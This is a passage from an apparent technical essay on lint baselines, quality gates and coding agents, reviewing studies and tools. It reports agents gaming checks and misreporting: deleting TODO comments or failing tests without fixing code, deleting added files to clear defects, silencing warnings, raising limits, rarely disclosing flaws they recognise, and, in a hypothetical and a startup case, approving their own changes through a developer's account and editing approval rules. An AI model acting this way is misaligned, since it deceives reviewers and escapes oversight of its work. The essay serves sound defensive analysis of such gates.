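The studies of comments partly support the worry about baselines. Writing a fault down does not by itself get it repaired, and the number of these comments can grow even while developers remove more than half of them. But the records do not all go stale. In four of the five Java projects, most of the comments eventually disappeared, largely because the code kept changing.

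A baseline is also harder to clear dishonestly. Suppose somebody tells an agent to "deal with the TODOs in `checkout.js`". The agent could delete the comment about discounts and leave the calculation as it was:

```diff
- // TODO: reject discounts above 100%
  const total = price * (1 - discount / 100);
```

The number of TODOs has fallen by one, but customers can still get a negative total. A gate for new violations will not flag this, because the calculation breaks no rule. If the team's checker counts TODO comments as violations, the agent has even improved its score. *SATDBailiff* (2021), which describes a tool for tracking these comments, warns that when a comment disappears, it does not always mean someone has fixed the debt. In 17% of the removals in the Camel project, people deleted the comment and left the method unchanged, which can be a sensible decision. There is no comparable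 figure for agents, although one person in the survey by Jahan and colleagues reported that an assistant had deleted a whole suite of failing tests.

If the agent deletes a baseline entry but leaves the violation in the code, the next check reports the violation as new. The checker can catch this because it can compare the baseline with the code, but checking a TODO requires a reader who knows what it meant.

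## Do coding agents copy, ignore or add to the violations around them?

Grandfathered violations look like any other code, whereas a TODO comment marks the code below it as unfinished. Suppose somebody asks a coding agent to add gift cards to an online shop. The agent opens `checkout.js` to see how the project does such things, finds 40 uses of `var`, and writes ten more. It could also leave out a safety check because the existing code does. If agents treat old code as a model for new code, every violation in the baseline is a bad example they may follow.

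A gate would catch many of the copies, because a copied `var` is a new violation. But some tools accept new violations close to old ones, as Rush Stack does within a function and RuboCop does within a file. A gate built on these tools would miss some copies, because an agent extending old code will often copy a violation from the same function or file. A gate would also miss copies of a fault that no rule covers, since the checker reports neither the original nor the copy.

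### What would show imitation

When an agent's code breaks a rule, the agent may have copied the violation from the code around it or learned it in training. For example, a model may have learned to write `var` from the millions of old web pages in its training data, and would then write it even in a project that never uses it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to give an agent the same task in existing code that follows the rule and in existing code that breaks it, and compare the results. Ideally they also run the task with no similar code nearby, which shows whether bad examples add violations or good examples prevent them.

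*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested how well language models complete code in places with a history of bugs. In its example, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original bug, a wrong call to `getPathIterator(null)`. However, the study focused mainly on training data. A project's history contains both the faulty and the corrected version of a line, and a model may have memorised the faulty one. Cleaning up the surrounding code would not necessarily stop the model from reproducing it.

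### The same task next to safe and unsafe code

In 2026, Sun and colleagues directly tested whether unsafe code elsewhere in a project affects what agents write. They took 20 known memory-safety flaws from five C and C++ projects, including FFmpeg, removed the code around each flaw, and asked agents to write it again from a short description that did not mention the flaw. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project followed a safe pattern and one in which it followed an unsafe pattern. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and did not crash on an input known to trigger the flaw.

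One task came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to build a file path by adding an identifier to the parent folder's path, which calls for a check that the result still fits in memory. Existing code for another type of card, in `pkcs15-myeid.c`, did almost the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the check when the existing code contained it, but left it out when the researchers had removed it, and the known attack then worked.

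All five agents had lower success rates in unsafe surroundings, by 25 to 49 percentage points and 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91% in safe surroundings and 42% in unsafe ones.

The researchers also had three agents write 96 small web services, each in a folder next to up to five finished services that the agents did not need. They then attacked the new services, for example by trying to read files outside the permitted folder. On average, insecure neighbours lowered the share of services that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points.

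The gap between good and bad neighbouring code was therefore 7.8 points, much smaller than the 35.4 points in the C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they have to rely on existing code to do the task. Legacy work usually requires this, so the 35.4-point gap is probably the better guide to it.

The 35.4-point gap includes both the harm from old flaws and the help agents got from good examples. The C and C++ tasks had no version without similar code, so the two effects can't be separated there. In the web services, more than half of the gap came from the good examples. The 35.4-point figure also applies only where an agent has something to copy. The researchers' automatic search found sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of 804 flaws, or about a third, and they chose their tasks from those.

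Bad examples had a narrow effect. When the neighbouring services contained only types of flaw that could not occur in the new service, the new service's security changed little and in no consistent direction. So a project full of `var` is unlikely to make an agent handle passwords less securely, but the 60 recorded uses of `Math.random` in security code might lead it to add another.

### Agents often recognise the flaw they copied

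An agent might copy a flaw because it does not recognize it as one. To test this, Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable C or C++ code they had written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw.

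An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what caused a choice, whether it comes from a model or a person. Here it agrees with the controlled comparison, which makes it more believable. Most of the time, then, the agents knew how to avoid the flaw but did not use that knowledge while writing.

The agents seldom mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in its final message in 11.8% of the vulnerable cases, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary of a change would usually not learn about the flaw.

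Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. This is a problem for teams with legacy code, because the instruction is a reasonable one to give. When agents were warned not to bring in bugs from existing code, or given a general reminder about security, the gap was still between 11 and 32 points. In the web services, agents also benefited less from good examples when given the warning than when told to follow the project's style. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on existing code in general, without making them better at telling safe code from unsafe code.

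### Would copied flaws multiply?

Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for the next agent. They tested only one step of this cycle, but their figures allow a rough estimate of where it would lead.

Let x be the share of similar places in a project that lack a safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of its attempts in safe surroundings and in 58% in unsafe ones. If the risk rises in a straight line between those two points, the chance that a new place lacks the safeguard is

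f(x) = 0.09 + 0.49x.

The share stops changing when f(x) = x, which gives x = 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18%. A project that starts clean would drift up towards 18%, twice the 9% it would have if the agent always worked in safe surroundings. A project in which every such place is unsafe would drift down towards the same share, because 42% of the new places would be safe.

On these assumptions, imitation makes a good project noticeably worse but does not cause a runaway decline. The number of unsafe places keeps rising in both projects because every batch of new code adds some. The straight line is a guess, and the failures include any attempts that did not compile. The estimate also leaves out reviewers and gates, which would stop some of the copies, and repairs to old code, which would remove some of the examples.

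### Written rules in projects that already break them

Many teams put their rules for agents in an instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md`. In a legacy project, the code can contradict these rules. For example, `AGENTS.md` may ban `var` while the file the agent is editing uses it 40 times.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) measured how often agents break such written rules on 300 tasks from 12 well-known Python projects, such as Django and pytest. A language model wrote an instruction file for each project from its existing documentation, linter settings and automatic checks. Sharma's system, also called ContextCov, then turned the instructions into 788 checks that a computer can run.

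Sharma ran checks on the projects' existing code, using rules taken from each project's own documents and settings. The checks reported 5,435 potential violations, and human reviewers judged 82.8% of a random sample of 384 to be correct. If that rate holds for the rest, the projects had about 4,500 real violations, an average of about 375 per project.

An agent given only the written rules produced a final patch without violations in 67.0% of its runs. When the agent also got the results of the executable checks and up to five rounds to correct its work, the share rose to 88.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the checks, because the same checks decided which patches were clean. Some of the violations the checks reported may also have been false positives.

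In about a third of its patches, an agent that had been given the rules still broke at least one of them. Sharma gives imitation of local code as a common reason, but the experiment did not test this, because all the runs used the same projects with the same old violations and none were repeated in cleaned-up versions. Sharma supports the claim with illustrative scenarios based on conversations with an agent about the rules of Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, and describes these as exploratory. In one scenario, an agent puts unnecessary brackets around a parameter, and Sharma suggests that it may have learned to do this from its training data, which is the rival explanation to imitation of local code.

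The results of Sun and colleagues make it likely that imitation caused some of these violations. How many is unknown.

### A clean-up that left the success rate unchanged

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), who both work at Sonar, built pairs of projects that would be ideal for answering this question. They used agents to make a second version of each of six Java and Python projects, either by cleaning up a messy project or by degrading a clean one. The two versions behaved the same, but SonarQube found far more issues in the messier one. For one project, it found 94 issues in the cleaner version and 2,825 in the messier one.

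Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version. Its solutions passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner versions and 92.1% in the messier ones, so the mess made practically no difference to whether the new features worked. The agent processed about 7% less text in the cleaner versions, although it processed more on 11 of the 27 tasks designed to bring out a difference. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited in the cleaner versions.

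Trivedi and Schmitt did not run SonarQube on the code that the agent wrote, and they say they cannot tell whether clean code leads agents to write clean code. Passing tests is poor evidence that the agent's code is clean, since most of the issues SonarQube reports do not change what a program does. For example, a feature written with `var` passes the same tests as one written without it.

### No real violations in small, fresh projects

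The best evidence against the idea that agents constantly add violations comes from Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. The study covers 348 chains, each consisting of one agent working through one task in one repository. In 168 of them, an agent built up a small web application in three successive steps, and checkers then looked for eight kinds of mistake, such as unsafe database queries. (The other 180 chains were single-step tests of whether agents respect security boundaries.)

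The checkers reported 31 findings in those 168 chains. Dhuri read each one without knowing which instructions the agent had received and judged all 31 to be false positives. In eight cases, the checker flagged a query that contained a fixed piece of text, although the agent had handled the user's values safely. The checkers found no real mistakes of these kinds, whether or not the agents had a file of written rules.

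The study also tested whether agents follow the rules less closely as a task goes on. In chains with the rules file, new findings per 100 added lines rose by 2.18 from the first step to the third (95% interval −0.08 to 4.96). The result is inconclusive, and 43 of the 51 chains that allowed the comparison showed no change. Since every finding in the finished code was a false positive, a rise would reflect the checkers' errors more than the agents' behavior.

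These results do not contradict the experiments of Sun and colleagues, because the surrounding code was very different. Dhuri wrote the 20 repositories for the study, and their main files had 57 to 123 lines. The repositories had no backlog of old violations for an agent to copy. An agent that writes clean code in a small, tidy project may still copy a missing check in a project like FFmpeg.

Dhuri's study also shows that agents sometimes follow written rules. One line of the rules file required a special key for any request that a customer's computer might send twice, such as a payment. OpenAI's Codex applied this rule to features whose task descriptions did not mention such a key. It passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file but only 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri accepts that the file's wording allowed this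 reading.

### What agents add to real projects

Field studies show how many violations agents leave in projects that people use, though they cannot give an agent the same task twice. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, the largest of these studies, examined about 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 public repositories. It ran ESLint, Pylint and the security checker Semgrep on the affected files before and after each commit.

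The researchers found 484,366 newly introduced issues. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any, but those commits averaged more than 17 each. Most of the issues (89.3%) were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6.0% were likely errors, and 4.7% were security issues. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

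The assistants also removed old issues. They fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and likely errors also increased overall.

The small improvement in code smells may not be real, because the study used a stricter test for introduced issues than for fixed ones. An issue counted as introduced only if it was on a line the commit changed, but it counted as fixed whenever the researchers' matching method found no counterpart after the commit. If an agent inserted a long block of code near the top of a file, an old issue further down could move too far for the method to match it. The issue would then count as fixed, but not as introduced in its new position. The reduction is only 1.6% of the code smells introduced, so a few such errors could account for all of it.

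The researchers found that 22.7% of the introduced issues they could follow were still in the newest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If issues disappeared at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest should have survived. This suggests that an issue either disappears early or stays for a long time, although the two age groups come from different periods and partly from different projects. If those projects made baselines today with the same checkers, up to 105,364 surviving issues introduced by AI assistants would become grandfathered violations.

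### Do some agents add more than others?

Changing agents might solve much of the problem if violations came mainly from the agent's own habits. In the 1,210 merged bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues studied, much of the apparent difference between the agents Cursor and Codex came from a single fix. Cursor's fixes introduced an average of 8.3 issues each, compared with 0.5 for Codex, but one fix was responsible for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues.

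When the researchers divided issues by changed lines, the differences between agents largely disappeared and were no longer statistically significant, though Cursor's median was still higher. The study included only 40 fixes by Cursor and even fewer by Claude Code, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Still, it suggests that the number of new violations depends more on how much code an agent writes than on which agent writes it. A team that gets twice as much code from its agents should expect roughly twice as many new violations, unless something prevents them.

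The most common issue was an agent writing the same string several times instead of storing it once. The study did not record whether the surrounding code already contained repeated strings.

### How agents' code compares with people's

Unlike those two studies, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared agents with people, in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. It tracked each added line to see whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and why.

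Overall, agents' lines were about as likely to be changed as human lines, but they needed corrections at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had replaced or removed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents also introduced 14% more Semgrep findings per changed line of source code than people did, and 51% more of the most severe findings.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger gap in almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Code from sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines introduced about 3.8 times as many security findings per line as code that people wrote themselves.

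The disagreement most likely comes from how the studies compared rates. Xia and Miller accounted for differences between projects. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, developers chose how much to leave to the agent, and they may well have given it whole prototypes while writing delicate changes to established products by hand. The 14% is the safer estimate of what agents add within a given project, though it also depends on which tasks people delegate.

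Xia and Miller come closest to testing in the field whether old violations make agents' work worse. For each project, they estimated how much more often agents' lines needed changing than human lines, and compared this with the technical debt that SonarQube had measured at the start. Projects with more debt tended to have a larger difference, as the imitation hypothesis predicts. But the estimated effect was a factor of 1.47 with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.36, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Even a clear effect would not have proved imitation, because messy projects may also have worse tests, less careful reviewers or harder tasks.

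### What before-and-after comparisons cannot count

The field counts of new issues all use the same basic method as a delta-only gate, which is to count A \ B. They therefore measure how many violations agents add, but not how much harm agents do with the violations already there.

On the shop's report page, an agent gave visitors access to an old unsafe function. A field study that used a line-by-line checker would record no new issues for that page, but it would have recorded one if the agent had instead written a second unsafe function that nobody could reach from outside.

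*Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes a real case in which GitHub's Copilot added a command to a project called hysteria2 with the setting `shell=True`, which passes text to the operating system's command interpreter. The paper notes that this was not necessarily exploitable at the time, but would become dangerous if untrusted text later reached the command. The study counted one security issue when Copilot added the line, and a developer later removed the setting. If somebody had instead connected the command to a web form, the danger would have increased sharply, but repeating the same line-by-line check could have found no new issue.

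The study counted an issue as introduced only if it was on a changed line, so it would also have missed a violation that an agent exposed by deleting a safeguard on another line, as with the shop's order query.

These counts include copied violations, since each copy is new, but they don't show where a copy came from. A researcher could look for evidence of copying by checking whether agents break a rule more often in files that already break it, but none of these field studies reports that comparison. The comparison would have to account for what each file does, because anyone writing code in a file that handles payments has more chances to break a rule about payments.

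Sun and colleagues avoided much of the problem by attacking the finished program instead of comparing two lists of warnings. An attack on the shop's report page would succeed whether the faulty line was new or old. Field researchers can rarely do this, because they would need a working attack for every possible flaw in thousands of projects.

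## How does the accepted number of violations rise?

A gate would block many of the commits that coding agents make. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits, depending on the assistant, introduced at least one issue that a gate with the same checks would have caught. Each time the gate blocks a commit, somebody has to fix the code or find another way to make the gate pass.

Suppose the shop's baseline accepts 1,000 violations and an agent's change adds 12. The table shows four ways to merge the change with all 12 still in the code.

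| What somebody does | Violations the checker reports | Accepted number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,012 | 1,000 | The gate reports 12 new violations |
| Regenerates the baseline | 1,012 | 1,012 | The gate passes |
| Writes a suppression comment for each of the 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 | The gate passes |
| Raises the limit in the rule that the 12 break | 1,000 or fewer | 1,000 | The gate passes |
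| Relies on 12 earlier repairs that nobody recorded | 1,000 | 1,000 | The gate passes |

The last row assumes a tool that compares counts. Only regenerating the baseline changes the recorded number, so a team that watches that number will not notice the other three.

### Regenerating the baseline

ArchUnit checks rules about the structure of Java programs, such as which parts may use which others. A team can "freeze" a rule, which records its existing violations in text files as a baseline. The setting `freeze.refreeze=true`, which is off by default, replaces the stored violations with the current ones and reports success. ArchUnit gives two good reasons to use it: the team has consciously accepted the current violations, or the format of the violations has changed.

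In its documentation, Apache asks developers of Flink, a system for processing data streams, to first try reworking any change that breaks a rule, or to request a better rule if the code seems fine. To record a new violation, they turn refreezing on, rerun the tests and turn it off again.

Refreezing may accept more than the developer intended, because it records all current violations of the frozen rules. If the change breaks those rules in three places and the developer has thought about only one of them, all three go into the store. If the developer forgets to switch the setting off, every later run will record whatever violations it finds and pass.

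Apache Flink also has a command for developers who modify a rule. It deletes every folder of stored violations in the project and reruns the architecture tests with refreezing on. This is reasonable, since old entries may well be useless after a rule has changed, but the command also accepts any violations of unrelated rules in the same change.

Faulty matching pushes teams to regenerate the stored file of accepted violations. In an issue filed with ArchUnit, a user describes adding a method to a class that already had frozen violations. The user had introduced no new violation, but the test failed and the stored file ended up empty. The old entries probably no longer matched the slightly different descriptions of the same violations, so the tool deleted the entries as fixed and reported the violations as new. Refreezing is the quickest way to get the test passing, and a developer who has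 had to do it several times for no good reason is unlikely to read the list carefully the next time.

### Silencing the warning

A suppression comment leaves the baseline unchanged and removes the warning before the gate can compare it with the baseline. For example, esplint, a tool that tracks ESLint warnings, has a `suppress` command that inserts a comment above every existing violation of a rule. In a file with 40 uses of `var`, this would lower the tracked count from 40 to 0, which can look like progress even though all 40 uses remain.

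Some systems tell agents to write suppressions. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript projects. If an agent cannot resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts `@ts-expect-error`. The agent marks the error for human review if the error looks like a bug, and otherwise adds a neutral explanation. Unlike a bulk baseline, this separates likely bugs from other errors, but only as reliably as the agent can judge them.

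*CodeCureAgent* measured that judgement on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from Java projects. The agent had to fix the code if a warning was right and suppress the warning if it was a false positive. It classified 304 warnings as false positives and suppressed 303 of them. One of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand, and 19 were wrong. At that rate, the agent suppressed almost 60 justified warnings, though this estimate is rough because the sample contained one warning per rule, which gave rare rules too much weight. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a current model should make fewer of these mistakes.

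The system's safeguards could not detect wrong suppressions, which should worry a team more. The system accepted a change if the project still compiled, the target warning was gone, no new warnings appeared, and the tests passed. A suppression comment meets all of these conditions whether or not the warning was justified, because it silences the warning without changing what the program does. Better models may make fewer wrong suppressions, but this kind of automatic check will not catch the ones they do make.

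Nobody seems to have counted how often agents write suppression comments in public repositories.

An agent can also remove a warning by deleting the feature that caused it. In Wynter's experiment, the largest model, working alone, removed or emptied files that the pull request had added in 44 of 125 runs. The planted defect was gone in those runs, so a gate that checked only for the defect would have passed them. When the agents worked with the external checker, which also warned them about deleted files, the largest model did this in none of its 125 runs. With that warning switched off, it did so in 17 runs, and the medium model's count rose from 2 to 29.

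### Raising a limit

Some rules set a maximum, such as a limit on a function's length or its cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of different routes through it). If the complexity limit is 10 and an agent writes a function with a complexity of 12, the agent can simplify the function or raise the limit to 12. If it raises the limit for the whole project, every other function can be that complex too, as with RuboCop's size limits.

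Raising a limit also removes old violations from the count. Suppose 200 of the shop's 1,000 recorded violations are functions with a complexity of 11 or 12. Once the limit is 12, the checker stops reporting them. A ratchet then records a fall of 200, and a dashboard shows a large improvement, even though those functions haven't changed.

Böckeler (2026), in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, gave agents some freedom over limits while rebuilding an internal analytics dashboard with AI. The project had hardly any written guidance on code quality. Instead, Böckeler added advice to some of ESLint's messages. The agent could use its judgement to suppress a warning about imprecise types if it gave a reason. It could also slightly raise limits such as the maximum number of lines if it thought that restructuring the code was unnecessary or impossible.

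The argument for raising the limit is that the warning comes back if the code gets even worse, whereas a suppression would silence it permanently.

The agent often raised the complexity limit, which it did not do with any other kind of limit. When Böckeler pressed it, it suggested good ways to restructure the code. Böckeler later discovered that the complexity rule gave the agent no explicit advice that raising the limit should be an absolute exception.

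This is one person's experience with one application, reported without counts. Complexity may also be harder to reduce than file length, which would explain the difference even if the missing advice had no effect. Still, the agent was clearly able to make the better repair but did not choose it unprompted, much like the agents that copied flaws they could recognise. Böckeler found the agent's suppressions and raised limits a good place to start a code review, which suggests that visible exceptions can be useful to a team that reads them.

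### Repairs that nobody records

When somebody fixes a violation but its entry stays in the baseline, the baseline has slack, meaning it allows more violations than the code contains. Suppose an agent replaces 15 of the 40 uses of `var` in `checkout.js` and the baseline still allows 40. The next agent can raise the count from 25 back to 40 without a report, because the gate passes as long as the count doesn't exceed the limit.

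A list of individual violations leaves less room for new violations than a count does. In arch_test, a tool for the Elixir programming language, an outdated entry can only let through a violation that matches it, such as one that returns when somebody restores old code. But outdated entries stay in the list until somebody runs the tests with an update flag.

Several tools try to prevent slack by recording decreases automatically. esplint stores the lower number whenever the count for a file falls, and ArchUnit deletes fixed violations from its store. Teams can turn this off with esplint's `--no-write` option, which checks the counts without updating them, or with an ArchUnit setting that blocks all updates to its store.

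Automatic recording only helps if the new record reaches the repository. If the check runs on a build server that discards its files afterwards, the lower count is lost. esplint therefore has an option that adds the updated record to the developer's commit. eslint-seatbelt, from the software company Notion, lowers the counts while developers work. Its check on the server fails if the record differs from the code in either direction, so a developer who fixes a violation but does not commit the new count cannot merge.

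The stricter check also catches slack that is nobody's fault. Suppose two agents work on separate copies of a file with 40 violations, and each fixes a different one. Both change the recorded number from 40 to 39. Git, which stores the code's history, treats these as the same edit and merges them without reporting a conflict. The record now allows 39 violations, but the code contains 38.

According to GitLab's *Frontend package boundaries*, developers manually run a script to regenerate the baselines (lists of accepted violations) after they fix violations, "so the count goes down". The script writes each list from the current code, so it presumably also records any new violations. GitLab has no automatic job that reports the real number of violations, so anyone who wants it has to run a command that ignores the baselines.

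| Tool | What happens after a repair | How somebody accepts more violations |
|---|---|---|
| esplint | It records the lower count, unless somebody uses `--no-write` | `--overwrite` |
| ArchUnit | It deletes the violation from the store, unless the team has forbidden updates | `freeze.refreeze=true` |
| eslint-seatbelt | It lowers the count, and the server's check fails if the record is out of date | `SEATBELT_INCREASE` with the rule's name |
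| arch_test | The entry stays until somebody uses the update flag | Probably the same flag |
| GitLab's lists | The entry stays until somebody runs the script | Probably the same script |

Using the same command to record fixes and to accept new violations is risky, especially with agents. biome-seatbelt, a similar tool for the JavaScript checker Biome, suggests instructing agents to run the update command after fixing violations and commit the new record. That is good advice if updating can only lower the counts. But if a team copied it for a tool whose update command stores the current state, an agent that fixed three violations and added one would accept its own new violation by following the instructions.

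### What happens when the reference moves

A gate compares each change with some reference, and the total can grow a great deal if that reference moves. Suppose a team lets each change worsen a measure by at most 1% compared with the last accepted state. If the measure starts at r₀ and every change uses the full allowance, then after n changes it is

rₙ = r₀ · 1.01ⁿ.

No reviewer sees a change that raises the number of violations by more than 1%, but at 1% per change the number doubles after about 70 changes. After 100 changes it has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so 1,000 violations have become about 2,700.

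With a fixed reference, the team would compare every change with the original 1,000, and the total could never exceed 1,010. However, any repairs would make room for new violations. If the team repairs 300, agents can add 310 without exceeding the limit. A ratchet avoids this by using the lowest total reached so far as the reference.

The table shows the largest possible total if the team starts with 1,000 violations, repairs 300, and then merges 100 changes under a 1% allowance.

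| Reference | Largest total after 100 changes |
|---|---|
| The last accepted state | 1,893 |
| The original 1,000 | 1,010 |
| The lowest number so far | 707 |

A strict gate allows no new violations, so the accepted total stays the same however many changes the team merges (1.00ⁿ = 1). Comparing each pull request with the commit it branched from, as Semgrep can, therefore doesn't raise the total by itself, even though the reference commit moves with every merge. The total grows when the team makes exceptions, usually by addition rather than by compounding. If the shop's team re-baselines ten times and accepts 12 new violations each time, the total goes from 1,000 to 1,120.

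A limit is more likely to grow by a percentage each time if somebody may raise it "slightly", because people and agents judge what is slight by the current limit. A complexity limit of 10 that goes up by 10% five times ends at about 16. An agent asked to raise the limit from 10 to 16 in one step might well have restructured the function instead.

Agents also shorten the time this takes. At 50 merged changes a day, they reach 100 in two days. A team that merges five a week needs 20 weeks, and somebody may notice the trend at a meeting in that time.

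### A baseline that updates itself

Cisco's DefenseClaw fully automates the moving reference. It monitors AI agents' add-ons rather than a team's source code. These include skills and plugins, which extend what an agent can do, and MCP servers, which give an agent tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. An add-on that was harmless when installed may change later.

According to Cisco's *Drift detection*, DefenseClaw stores a snapshot of each add-on and rescans it at regular intervals. For a plugin, the snapshot contains a hash of all its files, separate hashes of its settings and dependency lists, and the internet addresses that appear in its code. If a later snapshot or scan differs, DefenseClaw records an event in its audit log and can also notify another system if the team has connected one. Events include a new or more severe security finding, a changed settings file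 and a new internet address.

After recording the event, DefenseClaw stores the current snapshot as the new baseline. Cisco states that no command exists to approve the baseline. People can separately allow or block an add-on, but a recorded difference does not by itself trigger the check the add-on had to pass at installation.

Suppose a plugin that reads invoices is changed on Monday to send copies to a new internet address. DefenseClaw reports the address once. The next scan compares the plugin with Monday's version, which already contains the address, so it reports no difference. If the person responsible for reviewing reports was on holiday or mistook this one for a routine update, later scans will not report the address again.

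The event stays in the log, with the old and new values where DefenseClaw has them, and the scanner still examines the plugin in later rounds, but the team loses the reminder and the old reference. If the event concerns only a changed hash, the team also cannot tell from the log what the files used to contain, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

It makes sense for DefenseClaw to replace the old snapshot without waiting for approval, because otherwise it would repeat the same alert after every scan, and people would soon ignore all of its alerts. A delta-only gate is still safer, because it blocks a change until somebody acts, whereas DefenseClaw accepts the change if nobody does anything.

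### How often agents loosen checks

In public recordings of coding sessions, agents seriously weakened or evaded a check on their work without permission in about 2% of cases.

Edits to the files that control automatic checks are more common, but most may be harmless. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests by five agents. Of these, 2,383 (about 7%) changed the configuration of the systems that build, test and release software. Teams merged these requests only slightly less often than the others (67.8% compared with 71.8%).

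Ghaleb did not classify the edits by whether they tightened or loosened a check, so adding a test run and deleting an inconvenient one both count as configuration changes. Automatic runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for pull requests that changed the configuration of GitHub's own system and 74.9% for the rest. Ghaleb takes this as a sign that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. That may be true, but loosening a check also makes a run more likely to succeed, so the success rates are not enough to establish it.

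Ghaleb's count also leaves out most of the routes in the table at the start of this section. An agent can add a suppression comment or edit ESLint's baseline without changing the configuration that Ghaleb counted.

### A record that grew and one that shrank

The most candid account of a growing baseline comes from the e-commerce company Shopify and predates the widespread use of coding agents. In 2020 Shopify released Packwerk, a checker for Ruby on Rails applications. Developers divide an application into packages and declare which packages each may depend on, and Packwerk reports code that uses a package it shouldn't. Its baseline consists of "todo" files.

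Shopify's *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024) reports that the company's todo files were enormous from the start and "grew larger" with every new feature. A todo file grows only if somebody records more violations in it, which is easy. In package protections, an add-on for Packwerk, the instructions for allowing a new violation are to run an update command and commit the result.

Shopify's developers had a reason to keep doing this, since many of the rules turned out to be wrong. They had sorted code into packages by subject, such as delivery or billing, which often did not match how the program worked. For example, they had put a file called "shop billing settings" in the billing package. The file also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, which the program had to check on every request to a shop, so any code that checked for fraud depended on billing. Shopify solved this by moving the file.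 Being stricter about the todo list would not have helped. The number of accepted violations can therefore rise because the rules don't fit the code, as well as because the code is getting worse.

Shopify eventually cleared one small package of all its violations, as part of an effort that took many months. In the process, it discovered that Packwerk did not remove outdated entries from the todo file once all the violations were resolved. Almost nobody had noticed this bug in the years since the release. Shopify concluded that it was probably the first user to work through an entire todo file, and that Packwerk was finding problems far faster than people could fix them or wanted to. The cleared package still did not run by itself, because Packwerk could not detect some of its dependencies.

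At Notion, by contrast, the number of errors has gradually fallen, Sardesai and Teton-Landis report in *How we evolve code*. The company's internal version of eslint-seatbelt lowers the accepted counts automatically and requires approval for any increase, and Notion shows the totals on dashboards. Sardesai and Teton-Landis also say the system helped the company complete several large migrations, such as replacing an outdated way of writing parts of its web pages. They give no figures, and they are describing their own tool on their employer's site.

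Notion's stricter record may not explain the whole difference, because the two companies were also enforcing different kinds of rules. Notion's rules mostly banned an old pattern that had a known replacement, and Notion repaired the simplest cases automatically when it introduced a rule. Shopify's developers often had to redesign code to remove a single violation, and sometimes made the code harder to understand. A ratchet on Shopify's rules would have stopped the todo files from growing, but it would also have blocked many new features until somebody corrected the map of packages.

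## Who changes the baseline, and who approves the change?

At Notion, nobody can raise the number of accepted violations without approval. In the shop's project, anyone who can edit `checkout.js`, including the agents, can also edit the baseline.

Accepting a violation involves four roles. The proposer argues that the team should tolerate the violation for now. The writer changes the record, for example by regenerating the baseline. The approver can refuse. The later reviewer checks months later whether the reason still holds. In a team of people, the person who makes a change usually proposes the exception and records it, and a colleague approves it, but a single agent can easily end up doing all three.

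### One agent in three roles

Suppose an agent finishes the gift card feature and the gate reports 12 new violations. The agent decides that fixing them would take too long, regenerates the baseline, commits it with the feature, and approves the pull request through a developer's account. Anyone who looks at the history later will see a passing check and a developer's approval.

The check passes because the baseline is in the repository. A check that runs on the agent's branch normally reads the baseline from that branch too. If A is the set of violations in the agent's code and B′ is the baseline the agent has just written, then B′ = A and

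A \ B′ = A \ A = ∅.

This is true whether the agent added 12 violations or 12,000. A gate that read the baseline from the main branch would still report all of them, but the team would then have to merge every justified exception separately, before the code that needs it.

An agent could plausibly approve such a change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads two software engineers and directs many Claude Code agents. To prepare for a security audit, the company required an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding a bot's routine updates, all 263 merges into the main branch between 3 and 16 October 2026 met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers of an agent's work.

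Manji had made some of these decisions personally and had an agent submit them, but had left others to the agents. Neither the company nor GitHub recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 merges the agents decided on their own. The agents' credentials also let them change the approval rules, and in September they sometimes did.

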